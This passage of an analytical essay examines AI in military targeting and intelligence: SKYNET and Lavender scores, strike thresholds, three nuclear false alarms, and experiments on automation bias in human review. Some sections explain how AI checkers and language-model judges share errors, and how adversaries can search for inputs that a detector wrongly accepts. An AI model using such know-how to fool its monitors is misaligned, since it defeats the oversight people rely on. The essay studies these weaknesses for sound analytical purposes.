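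Nobody outside the government knows whether a SKYNET score ever led to a strike. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that the programme might have mislabelled thousands of Pakistanis. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* considers it unlikely that the scores alone selected targets, and much more likely that they were one of several sources for analysts and commanders. A second NSA presentation, also published by The Intercept, is consistent with that view, because it lists the courier models among several other analytics and includes a step called "Analytic Triage". Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", meaning records of calls and locations, but this does not show how much other evidence there was. The NSA declined to answer The Intercept's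 questions about how it used the results.

A lawsuit did not settle the matter either. Zaidan and another journalist, Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued the US government because they believed they were on its list of people to kill. The judge dismissed Zaidan's claim in 2018, ruling that any link between a SKYNET score and such a list was speculative. Kareem's claim went ahead until the government invoked the state secrets privilege and the judge ended the case, as Techdirt reported.

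If the scores were one source among several, the result is less alarming, but the other sources would still have to be strong. Starting from 1 per cent, one more independent source as good as the yard detector would raise the probability to about 52 per cent, and passing 95 per cent would take a second such source. A score can still justify looking more closely at a phone, since looking requires much less certainty than killing. But looking also does harm, and 4,400 false alarms would expose many people to it, including journalists whose sources need to stay secret.

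### Prediction and judgment

In the example of the yards, the detector and its test results supplied the 8.7 and 90 per cent, and the commander supplied the 20. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) calls the first kind of work prediction and the second judgment. Prediction here means using known information to generate new information, which covers recognising a launcher in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will go. Judgment means working out the payoff *u*(*x*, *θ*) of each action *x* in each possible state of the world *θ*. The commander has two actions, striking and holding back, and the two possible states are hostile and harmless, so there are four payoffs. *B* and *C* are differences between them.

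Textbook decision theory treats these payoffs as known, but in this model it takes time and effort to find them. Agrawal and colleagues use the example of a bank that must approve or refuse a card payment. The bank approves the payment if it is certain that it is legitimate and refuses it if it is certain of fraud. It needs to know how bad it is to turn away an honest customer compared with paying a thief only when it is unsure, and it cannot learn this from data about the payment.

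A bank can count both losses in money. An article in War on the Rocks points out that a military decision-maker has to put lives and the value of an objective on one scale, which "puts a price on life". Some people will reject this comparison for that reason. They can express part of their view by making *C* very large, but an infinite *C* would rule out every strike that carried any doubt.

In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) apply the distinction to armed forces. They see military judgment mainly as setting objectives and limits, including rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force). They expect automation to work best where data are plentiful and goals are clear, as in logistics. Where goals are clear but data are sparse, they expect errors such as attacks on the wrong targets. Intelligence work usually has plenty of data but requires difficult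 judgments, so they favour using machines to support people there.

*Prediction and Judgment* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2021) argues that cheaper prediction makes human judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter. This economic argument concerns how much judgment a military needs, but the military may not supply that much. The officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target exercised very little judgment.

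### Writing the costs down

A commander could decide once that a wrong strike is 20 times as bad as a missed one, put the 95 per cent threshold into the rules of engagement and let software apply it to every yard. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that a single human judgment can cover many cases in this way if someone can specify in advance which action to take under which conditions.

Militaries already set thresholds in advance, though seldom as numbers. Until 2017, for example, US rules for strikes in Somalia required "near certainty". Any threshold implies a judgement about how bad a wrong strike is compared with a missed one, even if nobody has discussed it. If near certainty meant 99 per cent, a wrong strike counted as 99 times as bad as a missed one. At Lavender's reported accuracy of 90 per cent, attacking everyone on the list without further checks would make sense only if wrongly attacking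 a man were less than nine times as bad as missing a militant. This calculation leaves out harm to anyone else in the house.

Written rules have advantages. People can spend weeks drafting them, lawyers can object, and the same standard applies to tired and rested officers. Judgment under pressure is often poor, and Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite a large body of research on why. The 20-second approvals do not support leaving everything to the person at the screen.

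But *C* varies from yard to yard. A harmless yard may hold a single guard or a dozen sleeping drivers. It may be next to a clinic, or the strike may come an hour before a ceasefire. A longer rule could cover all of these cases if the people writing it thought of them. Agrawal and colleagues compare this to writing contracts, and borrow an example from the economist Jean Tirole. Anyone can foresee that the price of oil may rise, yet the parties to a contract may still not think to link their price to it. An enemy makes this harder. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect a clever enemy to change the problem once it knows what the machine does well. It might start parking launchers beside clinics.

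Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines could handle common cases and very rare ones, while people judge the cases in between. In common cases, people have learned the best action and can program it. In very rare ones, nobody knows the best action, so the machine can apply a default, such as holding fire. This is safe only if the software can identify which kind of case it has, and it may classify an unforeseen case as an ordinary one.

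A fixed rule also repeats its author's mistakes on a large scale. At exactly the 95 per cent threshold, one strike in 21 hits a harmless target. If each of the roughly 340 targets a day that US forces struck in the war with Iran had only just met this threshold, about 16 a day would have been harmless. A commander who accepts the threshold for one yard may not accept that total, so she should probably work it out before signing the rule.

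### Learning the costs from past decisions

If nobody can fully specify how bad each mistake would be, software might infer it from past decisions. A model could use thousands of approvals and refusals to estimate how officers weighed one mistake against the other. Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2018 that no AI could work out human payoffs this way, beyond simple experiments in closed environments. That assumption looks too strong now that a language model can make a plausible guess at how a person would weigh two outcomes.

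A record of decisions does not by itself show how bad the decision-maker thinks each kind of error is. Suppose an officer approves a strike on a yard that the software rates 90 per cent likely to be hostile. He may think a wrong strike is only five times as bad as a missed one. Or he may agree with the commander that it is 20 times as bad, but treat the software's 90 per cent as if it were 99. The record looks the same in both cases. A model fitted on the assumption that he believed the 90 per cent would overestimate his tolerance for wrong strikes in the second case.

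Records can also be incomplete. The Gospel's training data left out rejected targets, so a system trained on that data could not learn why analysts had rejected them. Even a complete record would show only what officers used to do. US practice in Somalia changed sharply in 2017, so models trained on the years before and after would learn different trade-offs, and someone would still have to choose between them.

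### Waiting for another report

So far the commander has had only two choices, but often she can also wait and look again. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes a medical version of the rule that allows for this by using two thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the disease is too unlikely to be worth a test. Between the two, the doctor investigates, and above the higher threshold, the doctor treats without further tests.

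Another report is worth having only if it could change what the commander does. After one flag, a yard has an 8.7 per cent chance of being hostile. A second flag would raise this to 90 per cent, which is still below her threshold for a strike, so she should ask for a second report only if she is also prepared to ask for a third.

Waiting for more evidence risks missing a target that can leave. Another commander might think a wrong strike only five times as bad as a missed one. Her threshold is 83 per cent, so a yard with two flags already meets it. With *B* set at 1, striking now has an expected loss of about 0.10 × 5, or 0.50. If she waits for a third independent report and strikes only if it agrees, the expected loss falls to about 0.05, provided the launchers are still there. Let *q* be the chance that they leave first, and count a departure as a missed strike. The expected loss from waiting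 is then about 0.05 + 0.86 × *q*, which is less than 0.50 whenever *q* is below about 52 per cent. She therefore does better to wait unless the launchers will probably leave first, even though she already has enough evidence to strike.

Two flags are not enough for the first commander, whose threshold is 95 per cent. Under the rule, she should let the launchers go if time runs out before the third report arrives, because urgency does not make a report more likely to be true. But urgency can raise *B*. If the launchers are about to fire on a city, missing them is much worse than usual, and her threshold would drop to 90 per cent once *B* was about 2.2 times its original value.

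The value of Maven's claimed speed also depends on whether the target can move. Cutting the time from detection to strike from hours to minutes matters a great deal when the target is a launcher that will drive away within the hour, but very little when it is a building, because there is time to check what is inside before striking.

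## Why is it hard to automate the decision to trust a report?

The action threshold sets how likely a report must be to be true before a commander acts on it, but someone still has to estimate that likelihood. Test results may provide the estimate for familiar kinds of reports. When the kind of report is new or rare, a person usually has to judge whether to believe it, sometimes within minutes. Three unusually well-documented false alarms of nuclear attack give some idea of how people make that judgment.

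### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass Soviet attack with more than 200 submarine missiles. The attack was a test scenario that had got into the live system. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of White House and Pentagon memos, reports that the warning satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. Other command posts received some data directly from these sensors as well as NORAD's analysis, so officers noticed the conflict within a minute and judged the attack false within six.

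According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters took off anyway, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. The Archive says the simulated attack came from test software and moved to the regular display for reasons nobody could explain. It therefore calls it a distortion to blame a technician for loading the wrong training tape, as many accounts do. NORAD's commander later admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

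On 3 June 1980, a screen at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the US nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles approaching. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. The screen cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles, and some minutes later a Pentagon screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles.

Two US senators, Hart and Goldwater (1980), report in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected no launch, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The cause was a chip worth about 46 cents. To check that its lines were working, NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message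 in the format of an attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s, and NORAD's staff had no way of seeing what they were sending.

The alert still lasted about half an hour. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs it minute by minute and asks why nobody ended it sooner. When everyone was already convinced the data were false, the duty officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, which led a command aircraft in the Pacific to take off. Hart and Goldwater say he did this to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation far too generous. He thinks officers who could see that the sensors were clear still gave a lot of weight to a screen of random numbers.

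On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre that received data from early-warning satellites. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, the computers reported one US missile launch and then four more, and rated the reliability of the alert "highest". The alert had passed 28 or 29 automatic checks. But Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. Another group of operators had told him that they had registered no missiles, and he expected any US attack to be massive because he thought nobody would start a war with five missiles. He also knew the software well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his working time fine-tuning it, and that it had entered service before it was fully ready.

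He was right. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a US missile base reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors, which can happen near the equinox.

Petrov could do very little to check. He took some comfort that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. But the radars gave about 15 minutes' warning of an attack and the satellites about 30, so for the first quarter of an hour the radars would have shown nothing even if missiles had been coming. "I was only 50/50," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015). He became sure only 23 minutes later, when nothing had exploded. A retired Soviet general told the same newspaper that the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case.

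Petrov's correct decision does not prove that his method was reliable, since an officer who tossed a coin would have had an even chance of being right that night. His reasoning about the five missiles was sensible, but it would have failed badly if the United States had planned to open with a small strike on Soviet command posts.

In the American cases, software could have done much of what the officers did. After 1980 NORAD added programs to verify that each outgoing message matched the data behind it, and SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's warnings with the direct sensor data before alerting the crews. A program can make that comparison too. The decision to trust a report is harder to automate when no second source can confirm or refute the report in time, and several features of intelligence work make this common.

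### Checking the checker

If a second program rates the reliability of the first, someone still has to decide how far to trust the rating. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told the White House that in October 1979 a radar on the US West Coast had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine missile would land off Oregon. The radar had detected a spent rocket falling out of orbit. A rating program can also miss the same errors as the program it rates. Evidently none of the 28 or 29 checks in Petrov's system could tell a sunlit cloud from a missile.

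Checks can also cause failures. The false alarm of 1979 came from test software, and the one on 3 June 1980 came from a message sent only to check the lines. When NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration three days later to find the fault, the error recurred and SAC's crews started their engines again.

Using a third program to check the second raises the same question of whether to trust the checker. *Pramana* (2026), a proposal for verifying claims in networks of AI agents, calls this a "measurement regress". To measure a judge's accuracy, a researcher needs correct answers. If she doesn't have them, she needs a better judge, and then has to measure that judge's accuracy too. The regress ends when somebody directly inspects what the report describes. Without that inspection, a second checker helps to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. *Decomposing and Detecting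 Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that when one language model checks another, almost nobody tests whether their mistakes differ.

Existing tests are discouraging. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine language models judged the same set of about 1,000 items. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Using a different kind of program may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that the two tended to make the same errors.

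A checker can still save work if people use it cautiously. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which examined papers written by AI research agents, found that a conservative checker could certify 23 per cent of claims and was right about more than 90 per cent of those. It recommends sending the rest to human reviewers, since most of the uncertified claims were also traceable to their source. But the choice of checker mattered a great deal, as a second AI judge passed twice as many whole submissions as the first.

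*AutoVerifier* (Du, Dinh and colleagues, 2026) goes further and tries to automate the whole process for technical intelligence. The software breaks a document into single claims and grades the evidence for each, from experimental data down to bare assertion. It then compares the claims with other sources, giving less weight to sources that share authors or institutions, and checks for financial interests. The researchers tried it on a paper claiming that a quantum computer had beaten ordinary ones at a type of optimisation problem. The paper itself fully supported only 6 of the 20 claims the software extracted. Its quantum running times of 0.2 to 2.2 seconds also left out about two seconds of preparation, and including that time would remove most of the claimed advantage.

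The analysis is useful, and a reader can follow each step. But under this design, confidence depends partly on agreement among language models, which may make the same errors, and one case cannot show how often the verdicts are right. The people running it had no expertise in quantum computing, so they were poorly placed to notice mistakes.

Human organisations face the same regress. An agency that doubts a source asks an analyst, and if it doubts the analyst, it asks a supervisor. Automated systems differ only in degree, because two copies of a program repeat each other's errors almost exactly, which two analysts seldom do.

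### Too few cases to learn from

Software usually learns which reports to trust from past reports and whether they proved correct, but there are no suitable examples for nuclear attack. Hart and Goldwater found that US command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about unusual data or changes to the sensors in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and another 147 about possible threats to North America. None of the 3,850 involved an attack. A program that always answered "no attack" would have been right every time, but useless for detecting a real one. The officers' own record doesn't show whether they would recognise a real attack either, because it contains only false alarms that they rejected.

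Experience with false alarms accumulates. Forden and colleagues write that Russia gained more than 15 years of data on natural events that look like launches, and that the year after Petrov's alarm the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to view the US missile fields from a second angle. But organisations have to keep the records. Until June 1980 NORAD kept none of the false messages its own equipment produced, and its staff could only estimate that it produced them two or three times a year. Six days before the first June alarm, screens at two command posts had shown thousands of missiles for a few seconds. NORAD started a technical investigation, but nobody found the faulty chip before that alarm.

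Most intelligence questions concern events more common than nuclear war, but analysts often never learn the answers. An army may never learn whether a man it killed was a courier, and it is even less likely to learn about the couriers it overlooked. Software can learn well where answers come quickly and often, such as whether a ship reached the port that an analyst predicted. Simulations can supply some of the missing answers, but they include only what their designers thought of. If the Soviet designers had thought to simulate sunlit clouds in September, they could have fixed the problem beforehand.

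People have the same shortage of examples, but they have traditionally compensated with other knowledge, as Petrov did when he drew on his ideas about how wars start. Language models can now do this too, because their training covers a great deal of history and strategy. The remaining difference between people and models is one of degree, and it is probably shrinking. With so few real cases, it is hard to measure whose reasoning is better.

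### Deception

An opponent who knows what a detector looks for can fake it. Suppose an enemy puts decoys in harmless yards until the detector from the earlier example flags half of those yards instead of 1 per cent. A flag then multiplies the odds that a yard is hostile by only 1.9, down from 95. A program that relies on the old test results will still treat each flag as strong evidence.

An opponent can also try to get true reports rejected. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers who handled stray data so well in June 1980 could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. An enemy who causes enough false alarms may teach both people and software to ignore the next alarm, even if it is real.

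Historians deal with unreliable documents through source criticism, which means asking who produced a document, why, and what other evidence supports it. *Attacks by Content* (2025) argues that AI agents need to do this too. Early programs for scoring sources relied on the surface form of the text, which a forger can imitate. A newer method gathers outside evidence about the source's credibility and gives it to the model. This is much closer to what a good analyst does, but a patient opponent can plant some of that evidence.

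Software is especially vulnerable to an adversary who can search for inputs it wrongly accepts. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of programs that judge how well robots perform, warns that a checker's error can grow when developers optimise a robot to satisfy it. It recommends searching deliberately for inputs that the checker wrongly accepts, which robotics researchers had not yet done for checkers that learn from data. An enemy with a copy of a target detector could run the same search in private, trying thousands of camouflage patterns until one worked, and then use that pattern against every copy of the detector.

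People are also easy to deceive. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment and double agents to convince German commanders that the main invasion of France would come near Calais. But an enemy that obtains a copy of the software can rehearse a deception against it thousands of times, which nobody can do against a particular general. This may make software much easier to deceive than people, although the difference is one of degree. Software also has an advantage for the defender, because once engineers discover the trick, they can correct every copy at once.

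### Missing context

In 1979 US-Soviet tensions were fairly low, which made people somewhat sceptical of the warning from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. Designers could have given the warning computer some measure of political tension, but they could not have listed everything that might matter. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, similarly concluded that no system can cover all exceptions that lead to false launch reports. In one of its examples, the sensors correctly detected a Soviet training launch, but the missile's path seemed at first to lead towards the United States.

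Written procedures for people have the same limitation. Hart and Goldwater doubted that a checklist could cover every scenario. Podvig suggests that an extra option on the officers' checklist, roughly "I don't trust this thing", might have helped in June 1980, but none of the officers felt able to add it on the spot.

Language models have reduced this obstacle because they come with general knowledge that nobody had to list. A current model could easily flag five missiles as an odd way to begin a nuclear war. It is more likely to lack local knowledge that nobody has written down, such as a colleague's remark that the new software is not really ready.

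People often lack that kind of knowledge as well. The officers who saw the simulated attack in 1979 did not know it was a test. Defense Secretary Harold Brown responded by banning anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without first warning everyone concerned, and a program could receive the same warning.

Context can also mislead. Low tension is a poor reason to dismiss an alarm if the enemy is planning a surprise. The political scientist Scott Sagan argues, in the National Security Archive's summary, that officers might have launched bombers in 1979 or 1980 if the false alarm had come during a crisis or a Soviet missile test. Taking an alarm more seriously in a crisis is reasonable, but a false alarm is also more dangerous then. People still generally have more relevant context than software does, but this is again a difference of degree, and it depends largely on which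 information sources organisations choose to connect to the software.

### When acting changes the evidence

After the alarms of 1980, journalists asked Pentagon officials whether a false warning could start a chain reaction in which Soviet officers saw US crews preparing their bombers and put their own forces on alert. US sensors would then detect real Soviet preparations, which would seem to confirm the false warning. One official would not rule this out, and said only that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

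In ordinary intelligence work, acting on a prediction can also limit the evidence available to check it. If an analyst predicts that launchers will leave a yard within two days, and the commander strikes the yard today, nobody will know whether they would have left. An agency that watches the people its model scores as highest risk will learn more about them than about anyone else. If it trains the next model on those findings, that model may be more confident without being more accurate.

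Statisticians address this problem by making some choices at random. An agency could point a satellite at a few randomly chosen places each week to learn what its software tends to overlook. But no government would test how good its reports are by ignoring a random half of its missile warnings or bombing yards at random.

Human analysts face the same problem, so replacing them with software would not remove it. Software would, however, react faster. Even with people in charge, the US Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft two minutes after the first false reading on 3 June 1980, and the episode took 33 minutes to end. Two automated warning systems could react to each other several times before anyone telephoned to check.

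### Skill, judgment and wisdom

All of these obstacles trouble people as well as machines. Some philosophers and computer scientists have argued that there is also a deeper difference.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that human skill depends on know-how that nobody can fully write down as facts and rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart describe Air Force instructors who taught trainee pilots a fixed order for scanning their instruments. Psychologists tracked the instructors' eyes and found that they did not follow that order themselves. Petrov may have had this kind of skill. He told the BBC that the alert made him suspicious because it was so strong and clear, but it would be hard to turn that suspicion into a rule that didn't also reject alerts of real attacks.

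Dreyfus's argument was strong against the programs of the time, which mostly followed rules that people had written. It is weaker against neural networks, which learn from examples and also have skills that nobody can write down. Tacit skill also requires practice in which people see the results of their decisions. Petrov had plenty of practice with the satellite software but none with nuclear attacks, so his expertise was mainly in how the software behaved.

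In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) build on this kind of expertise. They compare a skilled operator to an animal handler, who knows from small signs what an animal is about to do without understanding its brain. An operator can likewise learn when a system is near the limit of what it does well, even if nobody can explain its outputs. This is a good description of what Petrov seems to have done. But learning a system this way takes time, and Wood and Rebera note that developers may retrain it every few weeks or months. The operator would then have to get to know it again.

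They also make a stronger claim, that people can respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify. They argue that if anyone could codify this ability, someone would probably have programmed it already. This does not follow, because a model can learn to do something that no programmer could spell out. Their best example is the "naked soldier", an enemy soldier who is taking a bath and whom an officer may legally shoot. The officer may hesitate, while a system that only identifies enemy combatants will correctly identify him as one. Current software can recognise that a man is bathing, but whether that is a reason to spare him is a question of values, which the system in the example was not designed to answer.

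Wood and Rebera treat human judgment as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up, and they advise commanders to rely on opaque systems only when they would otherwise run out of judgment. A commander who follows this advice can expect to end the day with almost none left, which seems risky because an emergency may come at night.

In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith distinguishes reckoning from judgment. Reckoning is the calculation and pattern recognition at which computers excel, while judgment also requires understanding that a representation is about a real world and caring whether the representation is accurate. The 1979 alarm illustrates the difference, because the warning computer processed simulated missiles exactly as it would have processed real ones, while the officers wanted to know whether there were any missiles.

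A program can compare the display with the sensors without caring about anything. Smith's distinction matters more when no one has specified which check to make, because someone who cares about the answer has a reason to keep looking. People do not always exercise this kind of judgment either, as SAC's second alert in June 1980 suggests. Smith claims only that existing machines lacked judgment, so he too leaves open whether the difference is permanent.

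Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued that computers ought not to make some decisions even if they can. In the 1960s he wrote ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist, and he was alarmed by how readily people confided in it. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he recalls that John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, had asked what judges know that we cannot tell a computer, and had answered "nothing". Weizenbaum thought this missed the point, which was whether a computer ought to decide. The decisions he had in mind call for wisdom, which he believed comes from living a human life. He also described how the Pentagon's computers turned genuine reports of the secret bombing of Cambodia into false ones. He thought officials believed the false reports partly because they came from a computer.

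This would be a moral difference in kind, so test scores alone can neither prove nor refute it. If software recognised real attacks more reliably than officers and raised fewer false alarms, more people could die if it were kept out of the decision, and Weizenbaum's argument gives no way to weigh that. His argument is most persuasive about the choice of what to do, where someone has to decide how bad it would be to kill the wrong people. Estimating whether a report is true takes much less of the wisdom he had in mind, and comparing a warning with the sensor data takes almost none.

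## Do human reviewers catch the machine's errors?

Armies and governments often guard against software errors by requiring a person to approve each output. People have caught some errors, including the three false nuclear alarms and, at a late stage, the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship. Experiments show more clearly how often people succeed, because the researchers know in advance which outputs are wrong.

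### Cockpits and control rooms

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operator, including noticing when the automation fails. But operators who no longer run the plant by hand lose the skills they need to take over, and people are bad at watching for something that hardly ever happens. Bainbridge concluded that automation can increase the need for training. She also pointed out that if a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people, its staff will struggle to judge whether a particular decision is right.

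In "Does automation bias decision-making?" (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students perform a simulated flying task that included watching gauges. Some students had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report a problem, the students using it responded 59 per cent of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97 per cent of the time. Psychologists call such a miss an omission error. The students with the aid also made commission errors, following its wrong instructions even though other gauges showed the correct reading.

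Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulator experiment that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, every pilot who received a false automated warning to shut down an engine did so. In interviews, the same pilots insisted that they would not shut down an engine in response to such a warning.

These results made automation bias a standard worry about any system with a human in the loop. Other research found the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, in which people reject correct advice because it comes from a machine. The same reviewer can make both mistakes, and measures to reduce one may increase the other.

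### Friend or enemy?

Most early experiments on automation bias involved aviation or medicine, and few involved military decisions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds. They first answered alone, then usually received advice and could change their answer.

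Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied the advice that participants received. It came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in training, and it could be right or wrong. Participants changed their answers 23 per cent of the time. After AI advice, the people least familiar with AI changed their answers about 19 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people who know a little about AI overestimate how well they understand it.

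Changing an answer was not necessarily a mistake, since the advice was often right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, looked more directly at mistakes. They gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds with AI advice, because the pictures in those rounds showed enough for people to check the advice themselves.

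| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 236 | 702 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The modelled rates are about twice as high as 3.9 and 9.0 per cent because they leave out the trials with correct advice. If half of the counted trials had wrong advice, cadets followed it in 20 of 258, or 8 per cent, and civilians in 143 of about 796, or 18 per cent. The model also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, knowledge of AI and attitudes to it. The modelled rates are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know how often a reviewer will accept a wrong recommendation.

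The 45 per cent figure for rejecting correct advice probably overstates how much people distrusted the software. If correct advice appeared in only half of the trials, people would have had to reject it about nine times in ten to reach that figure. More likely, the count includes people who had already given the right answer and kept it. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the software from confidence in one's first answer. The same way of counting would also credit people with resisting wrong advice when they had made the same mistake before seeing it.

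The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians did to what they knew about the adviser. They changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the advice came from an extensively tested adviser and 4.6 per cent of the time when it came from one still in training. The civilians' rates were almost the same for both. This is some evidence that cadets adjust their trust to the quality of the source, although users of a real system are unlikely to see a description nearly as clear as "extensively tested".

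Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, but they cannot show this. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, and ChatGPT was released in between. The cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, and the statistical model can adjust for this only roughly. The cadets answered a voluntary survey for a small amount of course credit, so no lives or careers depended on their answers.

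Two features of the test probably made wrong advice easier to resist than it would be in practice. Participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice, whereas an officer using Maven immediately sees the software's box around an object. The advice was also wrong about half the time. A review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more automation-bias errors when software is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The experiment did not test omission errors, because no participant had to notice a threat the software had missed.

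### Simulated strikes

Yahli Shereshevsky, Michael Gross and Ryan Shandler studied a task closer to the use of Lavender or the Gospel in *Black Box Warfare* (2026). They built a replica of a real targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. The gap was especially large when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. The abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion".

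These results seem to conflict with the Israeli officer's account of approving Lavender's targets in 20 seconds each. The officer may have been unusual, or soldiers may take more care when they know researchers are watching. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. But the results and the officer's account could both be true, because a participant in an experiment considers a few strikes with no others waiting, while an officer in a war may have hundreds of names to get through.

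The comparison with human sources also doesn't show whether people approved too many strikes. If participants approved 80 per cent of strikes based on human intelligence and 70 per cent of those based on software, they would be warier of the software, but both rates might still be too high. More detail helps only if it makes wrong recommendations easier to tell from right ones, because people will approve more of the wrong ones too if every recommendation looks more convincing.

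*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, reports a smaller Australian experiment on whether software changes the decision to shoot. Each of 81 trainee officers controlled a remote gun while watching a dozen short films in which a stranger holding a rifle, a phone or some other object approached friendly soldiers. Some films had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the correct nor the incorrect labels made a detectable difference to the trainees' decisions.

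Dobos and colleagues think the trainees ignored the labels because they trusted what they could see for themselves. The experiment had 81 participants, so it could have missed a modest effect. But the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that people review software best when they can see what it describes. An officer can see whether a man is holding a rifle, but not whether a pattern of phone calls makes him a militant. To check a Lavender score, the officer needs other evidence and time to read it.

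Senior officers also say their trust depends on how the software performs. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Each officer read nine descriptions of a military AI system and rated how much they would trust it. The descriptions randomly varied features such as the system's precision and the resulting civilian deaths. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and software shared control and 0.59 when the software was fully autonomous. Average trust fell to 0.47 at the highest level of civilian deaths.

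Lushenko concludes that officers do not simply defer to machines. That is true of their stated attitudes, but an officer who says that precision matters may still not notice when a precise system makes an error. The pilots who shut down their engines in 1998 also had sensible attitudes.

### People and software together

Even a reviewer who catches some of the software's errors can make decisions worse by rejecting too many of its correct recommendations. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It used a standard measure, *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

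People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74 per cent of people without it. But people with AI did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger for decisions among fixed options (*g* = −0.27). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as in most military decision support.

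The result depended heavily on who was better at the task. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, with a *g* of 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person reduced performance, with a *g* of −0.54. One experiment used the same design and the same AI accuracy for two different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
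| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that only people who are good at a task can tell when to trust the software. Bainbridge made a similar point about how hard it is to check a computer that makes better decisions than its users.

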